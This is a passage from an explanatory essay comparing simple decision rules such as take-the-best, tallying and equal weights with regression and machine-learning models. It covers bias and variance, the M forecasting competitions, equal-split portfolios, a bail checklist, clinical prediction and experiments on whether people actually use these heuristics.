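| 50 | 1.040 | 1.040 |
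| 200 | 1.010 | 1.025 |

The differences are small because most of the error is noise. With 20 students, the simpler model reduces the total error by less than 3%. If the department only wants to rank applicants, it doesn't need to estimate the shared weight, since any positive value gives the same ranking. That removes the remaining variance, which is why equal weights lose no accuracy on new cases.

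### Few cases, noisy outcomes, overlapping cues

Having few past cases matters more when there are more weights to estimate. Suppose the department has ten uncorrelated cues, half with a correct weight of 0.5 and half with 0.3. Using one shared weight adds a squared bias of 0.1 but avoids the variance of nine estimates, 9/*n*, so it predicts better with fewer than about 90 past students.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) found a similar reversal in real data. It compared take-the-best with regression on one of the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, where the task was to judge which of two houses had sold for more. The data set had ten cues and 22 houses, which form 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better after learning from 20 pairs, and regression did better after 100. The test pairs were new, but they were made up of houses that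 had already appeared in training, each in about nine of the 100 pairs. This may have helped the regression, so it might need more training pairs to overtake take-the-best on houses that neither method had seen.

Noise also favours the simple model. In the two-cue example, the break-even point is the noise variance divided by 0.02, so if the variance is 4 instead of 1, the shared weight predicts better until there are 200 students rather than 50. A department that wants to predict something noisy, such as career success twenty years later, should therefore keep to the simple model for longer than one predicting first-year marks.

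Redundant cues, which overlap in what they measure, also favour the simple model. Suppose the second cue is the student's rank in class instead of a test score, and it correlates .9 with grades. Giving rank slightly too much weight and grades slightly too little then does little harm, because students who are high on one are nearly always high on the other. The squared bias falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.002, and the break-even point rises from 50 students to 500.

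Sometimes a redundant cue adds nothing. Suppose that grades correlate .6 with the marks, test scores correlate .3 with them, and the two cues correlate .5 with each other. The best weight for the test is then proportional to .3 − .5 × .6, which is zero. The test predicts marks only because students with good grades tend to do well on it. The equally weighted sum of the two cues correlates only .52 with the marks, so it is better to use grades alone. When cues are redundant, one can use a single good cue or add up several of about equal strength, but it can be a mistake to add weak cues to a strong one.

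### When the cues settle the matter

The two remaining conditions reduce the bias of a simple rule, sometimes to zero. The first is *dominance*, in which one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. If Carla has better grades than Dan, the same test score and a better interview, she wins under take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum, provided every cue counts in the right direction, so you can choose between them without knowing the weights.

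*Cumulative dominance* is a weaker condition, but it also requires knowing the order of the weights. *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) explains it with two piles of American coins.

| | One-dollar | Fifty-cent | Ten-cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pile | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Second pile | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, so there is no simple dominance. But the first pile has more dollars (6 against 3), more coins worth at least fifty cents (10 against 8) and more coins in total (12 against 9). This is enough to show that it is worth more. The differences between the piles are 3, −1 and 1 coins, and the difference in value can be written as

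(1 − 0.5) × 3 + (0.5 − 0.1) × (3 − 1) + 0.1 × (3 − 1 + 1) = 2.60

Every bracket with coin values is positive as long as a dollar is worth more than fifty cents and fifty cents more than ten. Every running total of coins is positive too, so the sum must be positive whatever the exact values are. In such a case, take-the-best agrees with the weighted sum if it uses the same cue order. Tallying also agrees, except when it finds a tie. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006) used this idea in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* to explain why simple rules do well with yes-or-no cues.

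Mainz and Wuppertal lack this property, because Mainz leads in the running total at first but is behind at the end. That is why take-the-best and tallying could choose different cities.

The second condition is that each cue has more weight than all the later cues combined. Researchers call such weights *non-compensatory*. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 qualify, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. An option with a "yes" only on the first cue scores 4, and an option with a "yes" on both of the others scores 3. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 do not qualify, since the same two options score 3 and 4. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that with non-compensatory weights and yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always makes the same choice as the weighted sum.

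The proof does not cover numerical cues. The weights in the first example about Anna and Ben, 0.6 for grades, 0.3 for the test and 0.1 for the interview, are non-compensatory, and there the weighted sum and the grades-first rule both chose Anna. If Ben's grades had been +0.8 instead of 0, the grades-first rule would still choose Anna, whose grades are +1.0, but the weighted sum would favour Ben, by 0.78 to 0.40. Any lead in grades, however small, settles the choice under the grades-first rule, whereas a small lead adds little to the weighted sum.

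When one option dominates or the weights are non-compensatory, a simple rule can at best match the correct weighted sum. Simple rules win when the formula's weights have to be estimated from a sample. If most choices would be the same under any sensible weights, the simple rule has little bias, and its lower variance gives it the advantage.

### How the rules compare with one another

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, calculated how often different rules choose the better of two options when there are three normally distributed cues. They varied how strongly each cue correlates with the criterion and how much the cues overlap. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in four of their cases. Their version of take-the-best treats two options as tied on a cue if they differ by less than half a standard deviation.

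| Cues' correlations with the criterion | Overlap | Best cue alone | Take-the-best | Equal weights | Person with skill of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .6, .3, .15 | low | 70 | 72 | 69 | 66 |
| .6, .3, .15 | higher | 70 | 68 | 64 | 66 |
| .3, .3, .2 | low | 60 | 62 | 64 | 62 |
| .3, .3, .2 | higher | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Equal weights do best when the cues are about equally good and overlap little. When one cue is much better than the others, take-the-best or that cue alone does best, with the single cue gaining the advantage as overlap increases. The differences between the rules are larger when the outcome is easier to predict. Noise therefore makes the choice between simple rules less important, though it also makes fitted weights harder to estimate.

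The last column is for a person who weighs all three cues without a formula. Skill here is *G* × *R*ₛ from Goldberg's equation, which multiplies how well the person's weights match the best weights by how consistently the person applies them. Goldberg's typical psychologist scored .52. Hogarth and Karelaia found an average of .66 across experiments on 252 judgement tasks, with about 5,000 participants. They calculate that people generally need more than about .7 to do better than a suitable simple rule, and only a minority seem to manage it.

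The rules in the first three columns had an advantage because the calculation gave them the right cue or the right order of cues. When Hogarth and Karelaia made take-the-best and the single-cue rule choose cues at random, the average person did as well as these rules or better. Their analysis mainly compares people with rules and includes no formula that has to estimate its weights from a sample, so it measures the accuracy a rule loses through bias but leaves out the accuracy it gains from lower variance.

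### How common these patterns are

Şimşek measured how often dominance and similar patterns occur in 51 real data sets on subjects from ecology to sports, including the 20 from the 1999 contest. For each data set, Şimşek fitted a linear model and checked how often one could predict its choice between two options without knowing its exact weights. The table gives the average share of such pairs.

| | Numerical cues | Cues converted to yes or no |
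|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance, or no difference | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance, or no difference | 58% | 87% |
| First cue that differs gives the same choice as the model | 83% | 93% |

On average, only 17% of the models with yes-or-no cues had strictly non-compensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet the first cue that differed gave the same choice as the model in 93% of pairs. Cumulative dominance, which guarantees this agreement, held in 87% of the pairs and so accounts for most of it. Non-compensatory weights, the condition in Martignon and Hoffrage's proof, are therefore sufficient but seldom the reason take-the-best works.

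A rule that used only the first cue that differed between the options was on average 98% as accurate as the linear model with yes-or-no cues, and 94% as accurate with numerical ones. This shows that a one-reason rule can imitate a linear model in most real environments. But the rule took its cue order and directions from the fitted model, so someone without the model might do worse, or better if the model had the order wrong.

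The linear models chose correctly in 79% of pairs with numerical cues and in 74% after Şimşek split every cue at its median. That drop of about five points is larger than take-the-best's three-point average lead over regression in the 1999 contest, so the earlier contests may have been unfair to the linear models.

### Using less of the information, or none

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules often beat regression, but they deny that leaving out information is what helps. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is what one assumes about the weights before seeing any data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the estimate. Ridge regression, a standard method in machine learning, has such an assumption built in. It chooses the weights that minimise

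squared error on past cases + *θ* × sum of the squared weights

When *θ*, the strength of the prior, is zero, the method is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the direction of every cue is known, and proved that the ratios between the weights then approach one as the weights shrink. A choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so with an infinitely strong prior the method becomes tallying. A second model, whose prior reduces the influence of correlations between cues, becomes take-the-best in a similar way.

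They then tried the whole range of priors on the 20 data sets from 1999, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. In every data set, some intermediate prior predicted better than both tallying and regression.

The two-cue example shows how this can happen. Suppose the department estimates both weights by regression and then moves each one part of the way towards their average. Moving them all the way gives the shared-weight model. With 50 students, both extremes have a squared error 0.02 above the variance they have in common, the regression because of scatter and the shared weight because of bias. Moving halfway leaves a quarter of the scatter and a quarter of the bias term, 0.005 + 0.005, so the extra error is 0.01. At every sample size, some intermediate point is better than either extreme.

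That point is hard to find. In the example, the department should move the weights about 70% of the way with 20 students and 20% of the way with 200, but it can calculate this only if it knows how far apart the correct weights are. Parpart and colleagues scored every strength of prior on the test pairs, so their results show that a good strength exists but not that anyone could have chosen it beforehand. Şimşek's linear models used a strength chosen from the training cases alone, and this improved on ordinary regression by only 1.2 percentage points with numerical cues and 0.5 with yes-or-no cues.

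They also found that regression predicted better than tallying when they gave it the direction of every cue. The usual less-is-more effect returned when the methods had to learn the directions from the sample. Much of regression's disadvantage on small samples therefore seems to come from counting a cue in the wrong direction. Ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that better grades are a good sign, can often prevent this mistake.

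Parpart and colleagues seem right that giving information less weight works better than discarding it when one has a computer and a reasonable prior. This doesn't weaken the case for a rule on a printed form, which only has to perform nearly as well. But Parpart and colleagues also quote a stronger claim by Gigerenzer and Brighton, that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort, and their argument does undermine that claim.

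*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) derives nearly the opposite conclusion from active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses whatever minimises a quantity called expected free energy. The agent is unsure how reliable its evidence is. If it thinks extreme values of that reliability are likely enough, its best policy is to stop after a limited number of cues. Under a further condition, this policy gives the same choices as take-the-best.

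The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different scoring. Parpart and colleagues count only correct predictions. Bogdan's agent also incurs an explicit penalty for committing itself to a view of its own reliability, and each further cue adds to that penalty, so it is less surprising that the agent stops early. The experiment in Bogdan's paper had seven language models answer questions with shorter or longer reasoning, so it did not test cue-based prediction either. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 points on questions without settled answers. The derivation offers a possible reason why a Bayesian might use take-the-best, but it gives an admissions office no new way to tell when the rule will predict better than regression.

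### Can one know in advance?

Gigerenzer's group calls the fit between a rule and its environment *ecological rationality*. Applying the idea requires recognising the environment before choosing the rule, and some conditions are easier to check than others.

A department can see dominance by comparing two applicants' files. It can also use the grades and test scores in the files to check whether its cues overlap, without knowing any outcomes. It knows how many past students it has. Noise is harder to judge, though a long record of poor predictions can be a sign of it.

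The main problem is the relative sizes of the weights, because estimating them takes the data that are missing. In the two-cue example, the correct weights differ by 0.2. With 50 students, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(2/50), which is also 0.2. At this break-even point, about one sample in six would wrongly give the test more weight than grades. With 20 students, it would be about one in four. A department near the break-even point can't tell whether it has passed it, but equal and fitted weights will predict about equally well there. Einhorn and Hogarth's advice to fit weights only when the data reliably show that they differ is therefore sensible.

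An alternative is to test several methods on past cases held back for the purpose, but this works well only with a lot of data. Suppose two methods disagree on a fifth of all choices, which is in the middle of the range that Hogarth and Karelaia found for pairs of simple rules. A lead of three percentage points in accuracy would be twice its standard error only after about 900 independent test decisions. An office that can set aside 900 outcomes for testing probably has enough data to fit a good regression.

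Hogarth and Karelaia conclude that simple rules save effort but require knowledge, since people need "maps" that show when to use each rule. Experts may have such maps for familiar tasks. For instance, knowing that grades are by far the best cue is enough to choose a rule that starts with grades, and people can learn this from other departments' records instead of their own.

A regression fitted to past records cannot account for later changes in the correct weights. Suppose a new examiner reverses the two weights, so that the correct weight is now 0.3 for grades and 0.5 for the test. A regression that had learned the old weights perfectly from thousands of students would now have a squared bias of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while the shared weight of 0.4 would still have a squared bias of 0.02. If the department expects such changes, it has a reason to prefer the simple model even when it has plenty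 of data.

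## How do simple rules compare with complex models on real decisions?

Firms, hospitals and courts also face changes like the arrival of a new examiner. Researchers have compared simple rules with complex models on many decisions in these settings, and the simple rules have often, but not always, done better.

### Forecasting competitions

A firm that wants to predict next month's sales usually has a *time series*, a list of past figures at regular intervals. Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest ways to extend it, makes each new forecast by moving the previous one part of the way towards the actual figure. If the forecast was 100 units, sales were 120 and the method moves 30% of the way, the next forecast is 106. Robert Brown developed the method around 1960 to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, using the mechanical calculators of the time.

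In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested many forecasting methods on 111 time series. Exponential smoothing did better than the more elaborate models of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, which most statisticians preferred. Some critics blamed the result on the researchers' lack of skill, so the next comparison, in 1982, was open to anyone. Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that it largely confirmed the earlier results. Complex methods were not necessarily more accurate, and averaging the forecasts of several methods usually beat the individual methods.

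Makridakis has continued to run these contests, known as the M competitions. The table leaves out the second, in which forecasters could use their judgement to adjust statistical forecasts, but doing so did not make the forecasts more accurate.

| Competition | Data | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1982 | 1,001 series of 9 to 132 figures | Exponential smoothing, adjusted for the seasons |
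| Third, 2000 | 3,003 series of 14 to 126 figures | The Theta method and a commercial program |
| Fourth, 2018 | 100,000 series | Exponential smoothing combined with a neural network |
| Fifth, 2020 | 42,840 series of Walmart's daily sales | Averages of machine-learning models |

In 2000 the organisers concluded that simple methods had won again, but this was already doubtful because the commercial program chose among many models for each series. The Theta method looked complicated too, until Hyndman and Baki Billah showed in 2003 that it amounts to averaging a straight trend line and a form of exponential smoothing. Neural networks did badly. More than 60 algorithms entered a follow-up contest in 2006 on 111 of the same series, and none beat the original entrants. Hyndman's explanation is that 126 figures are too few to fit a good neural network.

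*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the winning hybrid in the fourth competition was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of standard statistical methods. But all six entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark, and five of them did worse than a forecast that repeated the last figure with a seasonal adjustment.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, then ran leading methods from the first, third and fourth competitions on the data from all three. The newest method, which used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard forecasts, did best on almost every measure, even on the series from 1982. Simple methods therefore did well in the early competitions partly because the complex methods of the time were poor.

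Machine learning won the fifth competition outright. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best exponential-smoothing benchmark, and that the other leading entries also used machine learning. In the early contests, a method was usually applied to one short series at a time. For the fifth, Walmart supplied sales of 3,049 products in ten stores over 1,941 days, up to 59 million figures, so one model could learn from thousands of related series at once. The models could also use prices, promotions and holidays. Even exponential smoothing became 6% more accurate when it included promotions and special events.

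The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, used a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Every forecast was the equally weighted average of six such models. The entries in second and third place also averaged their models equally, so all three of these very complex methods used Dawes's equal weights as their last step.

An ordinary shop would gain less than these figures suggest. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the exponential-smoothing benchmark. On average, the top 50 reduced the error by 40% for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products. Kolassa (2021) reports in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that the winner beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series.

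Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, also doubts that better forecasts reduce stock by much. A store that can order only in packs of eight will order one pack whether the forecast is four units or six. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products came in packs of one. But Kolassa expects complex models to have a clearer advantage at retailers that run many promotions, which Walmart mostly avoids.

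### Splitting money equally

Harry Markowitz's method for dividing money among investments maximizes expected return at a given level of risk. It requires an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For 25 assets, that makes 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 numbers to estimate, and for 50 assets it makes 1,325. The equal split, or 1/*N* rule, which Markowitz used for his own retirement savings, puts the same amount into each asset and requires no estimates.

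Expected returns are especially hard to estimate. Suppose a fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years, the standard error of its average monthly return is 5/√120, or 0.46 percentage points, which is about 5.5 points a year. An investor could not tell this fund from another whose true return was two points a year higher, but the optimised portfolio would depend heavily on that difference.

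In 2009 DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with splitting money equally among the assets, using seven datasets. No model was consistently better than the equal split in its return relative to risk, or in how much trading it required. Using figures that match the US stock market, they calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Analysts usually work with ten years of data.

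Gigerenzer retells this as a story in which investors can switch to the complex method in 2500. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, objects that the research behind the story is less clear-cut. Finding that no model consistently beats the equal split is a weaker result than finding that the equal split is best. The 500-year figure also applies only to portfolios of 50 assets and to the kinds of model used in the calculation, so a method with fewer numbers to estimate might need much less data.

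Other researchers have since published optimising rules that beat the equal split. Li argues that these successes depend on which datasets the researchers chose. In Li's tests, the optimising rules did significantly better than the equal split in no more than 10% of datasets, and most did worse when all the results were combined.

*Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) reports that optimised portfolios with carefully chosen limits beat fixed weights. But the problem involved only three kinds of asset, for which Markowitz's method needs nine numbers instead of 350. The forecasting model was also deliberately simple, using ridge regression, which pulls its weights towards zero. I think the result favours a small model over no model but is little evidence for large ones.

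Two other recent studies examine when the equal split does well. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that equal weights are nearly optimal in many real datasets. Over short periods, noise makes it worth staying close to equal weights. Over longer periods, covariances are stable enough to make optimised weights more competitive. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, compare the equal split with the market portfolio, which holds each company in proportion to its total value. The equal split has usually earned more, but it falls behind when a few large companies take up a growing share of the market. In a simulation on past prices from 1995 to 2024, a strategy that moved money between the two portfolios according to forecasts earned more than either, after trading costs.

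The sixth M competition tested forecasts and investment choices against future prices. In each of twelve four-week rounds from March 2022, teams forecast how 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return, and chose a portfolio. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 163 teams that took part from the start. Only 47 of them earned a better return relative to risk than an equal split across all 100 assets. Only 38 forecast better than a benchmark that gave every asset an equal chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking.

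Eleven teams did both, about as many as would be expected if the two successes were unrelated (38 × 47/163 ≈ 11), so good forecasts did not visibly lead to good portfolios. But the competition lasted only a year, and 39 of the teams never updated their first entry, so the results may understate what determined professionals can do.

### Lost customers and flu

An online shop seldom learns that a customer has left. Many managers use a *hiatus rule*, which counts customers as gone if they have bought nothing for a set time, such as nine months. In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, a standard tool in marketing research. The model assumes that each customer buys at random moments, at a steady personal rate, until leaving for good at a random time. It uses purchase records to estimate how these rates vary among customers.

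| Firm | Hiatus rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer (nine months) | 83% | 75% |
| Airline (nine months) | 77% | 74% |
| Online CD shop (six months) | 77% | 77% |

The figures are the shares of customers each method correctly classified as active or inactive. Simple rules also did as well as the model at identifying the future best customers. The model was better at forecasting customers' total purchases, which matters to a firm planning its stock but not to one deciding whom to send a catalogue.

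The other well-known case is Google Flu Trends. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay. In 2008 Google began to estimate the current share from people's searches. It had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 past figures and kept 45 terms. Among so many candidates, some will match by chance, and others, such as those about high-school basketball, match because they are popular in winter. The model missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. After a revision, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

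Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related will be the same this week as in the most recent week with data. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's model.

The searches were still useful. David Lazer and colleagues had reported in 2014 that a model based on older CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 points in a later test period, against 0.49 for Google's. A model that combined the CDC figures with Google's estimates had an error of 0.23. Google's mistake was to use searches instead of the official figures when it could have used both.

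### Hospital beds and bail

Green and Mehr designed their fast-and-frugal tree at a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. They had first given the doctors a chart of some fifty probabilities and a formula for calculating each patient's risk. Decisions improved and stayed better after they took the chart away. The doctors seemed to have learned which cues mattered and to have little need for the numbers, so Green and Mehr built the tree from those cues.

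In their comparison, the tree detected heart attacks better than the doctors or the formula, with fewer false alarms. But only 15 of the 89 patients had had a heart attack, so one more missed case would lower the detection rate by about seven percentage points. The tree's cues also came from the research behind the chart, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do without such research.

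The evidence on bail is much stronger. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, describe a method for turning a regression into a checklist:

1. Choose a few cues, adding at each step the one that improves the prediction most.
2. Fit a regression to those cues alone.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is, say, 10, and round them all to whole numbers.

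For bail, the researchers skipped the first step because age and previously missed court dates were already known to be the best cues. They set the points using a third of 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences.

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

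One possible rule is to release every defendant with fewer than 10.5 points and set bail for the rest. A 19-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 8 and is released, while a 23-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and has bail set.

Jung and colleagues estimate that this two-cue checklist would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used 64 facts about each case and did almost exactly as well as the checklist.

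As in the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody knows what defendants would have done if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes with another model, which assumes that the judges used no relevant information outside the file. To test this assumption, they supposed that a hidden fact doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. This usually changed the estimated share of missed court dates by only about half a percentage point.

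They also tested the method on 22 public datasets, on subjects such as credit, heart disease and wine quality. Checklists with at most five cues and whole-number weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regression on all the cues, 38 on average, was about as accurate, and the random forest reached 0.92. This means that, given one case with the outcome and one without, the checklists ranked the two wrongly about 13 times in 100, and the random forest about eight.

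Jung and colleagues explain the small loss by treating simplification as random noise in the scores. Suppose the full model's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among people who do and don't have the outcome. If *γ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model)/√(1 + *γ*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With a full model at 0.80 and a *γ* of 0.25, the simple rule has an AUC of 0.77. Jung and colleagues call the two comparable as long as *γ* is at most 1, but at that value the AUC would fall to 0.72, which many hospitals would think a serious loss.

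### Logistic regression and machine learning in medicine

Logistic regression is more complex than a checklist but much simpler than most machine learning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, describe a 2019 review of 145 comparisons of the two methods that were at low risk of bias and used tables of patient data. On average, machine learning had no higher AUC than logistic regression. The review provides little evidence about calibration because 56 of the 71 studies did not report it.

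Hu and colleagues find this unsurprising. Patient datasets tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen cues whose effects on the outcome are mostly linear, so a flexible method has few complex patterns to detect. Machine learning also needs more data. One study they cite found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per cue as logistic regression. Machine learning is clearly better with medical images and free text, where nobody can list the useful cues in advance.

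A newer kind of model weakens the case for simple rules on small samples. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. It makes predictions for a new table in seconds without being refitted. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat the best earlier machine-learning methods, even when those had been tuned for hours.

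Such a model starts with assumptions about what tables usually look like, so it has less to learn from the sample. This fits Parpart and colleagues' argument that a good prior beats both tallying and plain regression. However, Hollmann and colleagues did not test the model against rules such as take-the-best. A doctor also could not work out its answer by hand.

### What separates the wins from the losses

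The number of cases per quantity a model has to estimate explains many of these results, as the reasoning about bias and variance would suggest. Ten years of returns are too few to estimate 350 quantities but may be enough for nine. Neural networks failed on series of 126 figures, but machine learning won when it could pool thousands of series.

The bail study shows that more data doesn't always help the complex model. The random forest had 165,000 cases to learn from, but two cues already contained nearly all the useful information in the file. Walmart's sales depended on prices, holidays, the day of the week and the store, and the models that used all of these did better. A complex model therefore needs both enough cases and enough cues that add new information.

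Simple rules have the advantage when conditions change and nothing in the records explains why. Google's model relied on how people had searched for flu in earlier years and failed when the flu season or the searches changed, whereas a rule that starts from the latest figure adjusts every week. A shop's sales are also unstable when it runs promotions, but a model that includes the promotions should then do better than exponential smoothing. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, want to build human-like shortcuts into machine learning for changing environments, but they expect no benefit where computing power for training is nearly unlimited and the future resembles the past.

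It also matters where a rule's cut-off comes from. Managers who knew their customers set the nine months in the hiatus rule without needing purchase records, whereas the Pareto/NBD model had to be fitted to those records. A new firm has no such experience and would have to estimate the cut-off, though estimating a single number takes little data. Jung and colleagues took their points from the data, but data can't determine whether 10.5 is the right cut-off for bail, because that depends on how a court weighs missed court dates against people in jail.

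### What a transparent rule costs

A judge can apply the bail checklist without a computer, and a defendant can check the result. Anyone can also see its flaws. For example, nobody over 50 can reach 10.5 points, however many court dates they have missed, and a court that disliked this could change the checklist. A random forest might treat older defendants in the same way without anyone noticing. Kolassa makes a similar argument about sales forecasts. When a firm makes millions of them a day, some will be badly wrong, and staff who get no explanation stop trusting the system and make up their own forecasts.

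However, the simple rules scored an average of five points of AUC lower than the complex models on the 22 datasets. That is a serious drawback when the task is to tell malignant cells from harmless ones, since few patients would accept more missed cancers in exchange for a rule they could work out themselves. Explaining a complex model after the fact only partly makes up for its opacity. Hu and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to judge how good such explanations are.

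The accuracy lost by using a simple rule varies so much between tasks that it makes sense to measure it each time. An office can fit a complex model to its past cases, even if it never intends to use the model, and compare its accuracy with the simple rule's on cases not used to fit it. For bail, the difference was close to zero, so a court would lose almost no accuracy by using the checklist. For Walmart's total sales, it was about 40%, so a supply manager would need a very good reason to prefer exponential smoothing.

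## Do people actually decide by these rules?

The accuracy of the two-cue bail checklist doesn't show that any judge decides that way. Gigerenzer, though, claims that many gut feelings are simple rules that people apply without noticing. If the interviewer who preferred Ben was following such a rule, the interviewer's choices should match it even where other methods give a different answer. The interviewer should also consider the cues in the rule's order, stop where it stops, and be unable to state the rule. Researchers have often tested people's choices and how they search for cues, but seldom whether they are aware of the rule.

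### How to tell which rule someone uses

Suppose people judge which of two firms' shares will do better, using four yes-or-no cues about each firm. One firm has a "yes" only on the most valid cue, and the other has a "yes" only on the remaining three. Someone using take-the-best picks the first firm, and someone tallying picks the second. Researchers present many such pairs and assign each person to the strategy that matches most of their choices, allowing for occasional slips.

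It is hard to tell from people's choices which strategy they use, because the strategies usually agree. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, used four cues with validities from .69 to .80, which give 120 different pairs of firms. By their count, take-the-best and the correct weighting disagreed on only eight of these pairs. Someone who added up all the cues using non-compensatory weights would make the same choice as take-the-best on every pair.

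Researchers therefore also hide the facts and record which ones people uncover, in what order, and whether they stop at the first one that differs between the options. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that these records can mislead too, because a person who is adding up weighted cues may also start with the most valid one and stop once the remaining cues cannot change the result.

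When people decide from memory, researchers can't record which cues they click on, but response times can help show which rule they use. Take-the-best should take longer when the first cue that differs is further down the list, whereas adding up all the cues should take about the same time for every pair. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reports that people whose choices fit take-the-best do show its pattern of response times. *Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) combines choices and response times to estimate how likely it is that each person used take-the-best, a weighted sum, equal weights or guesswork. It also cites evidence that cues which take-the-best ignores can still affect its apparent users' speed and confidence, so some of them may consider more cues than the rule uses.

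### Paying for facts

In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, Bröder (2000) had people play stockbrokers predicting which of two shares would earn more. Before choosing, they could buy up to four facts about the firms. When facts were expensive, 65% of participants chose as take-the-best does, but when facts were cheap or free, only about 15% did. The task made the rule easy to follow, because Bröder told participants how valid each fact was as a predictor and sold the facts only in order of validity.

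Newell and Shanks removed that help. Their 16 participants practised on 60 pairs of firms, then made predictions for 120 more, for which they could buy facts in any order at a penny each. On 15% of trials, those who earned 5 pence for a correct prediction kept buying after they had found a difference between the firms. Those who earned 10 pence did so on 64%. Only one of the 16 followed take-the-best throughout, largely because people had not learned which cues were best. When Newell and Shanks told 12 other people the order of the cues, about half followed the rule. Those who did earned £4.60 on average, compared with £3.56 for the rest.

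A third experiment, with 24 people, also removed chance, so that the firm with the stronger facts always won. Newell and Shanks report that 75% of participants followed take-the-best, but that figure covers only the 16 people who had the cues in the right order, and it counts one person who guessed on 86% of trials as following the rule. Of all 24 people, 11 (46%) searched in the right order and usually stopped searching when the rule required.

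The others lost money by ignoring the rule. Over the 120 pairs, take-the-best would earn £3.50, guessing £3.00 and buying every fact £1.20. Some participants in the second experiment had said the random outcomes made them distrust a single fact. But when the outcomes were no longer random, a quarter of those who searched in the right order still bought too many facts.

Newell and Shanks then printed the eight pairs on which take-the-best gives the wrong answer, with all the facts visible. Eleven people had followed the rule and got all eight wrong at the computer, but only two did so on paper. So people who use take-the-best when they have to pay for facts may drop it when the facts are free.

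### Learning when to use a rule

*SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) reports four experiments in which people received feedback. After enough practice, the strategy that worked best in the task also predicted their choices best. Rieskamp and Otto explain this with a learning process in which each strategy has a score. People pick a strategy with a probability proportional to its score, and whatever the strategy earns is added to that score.

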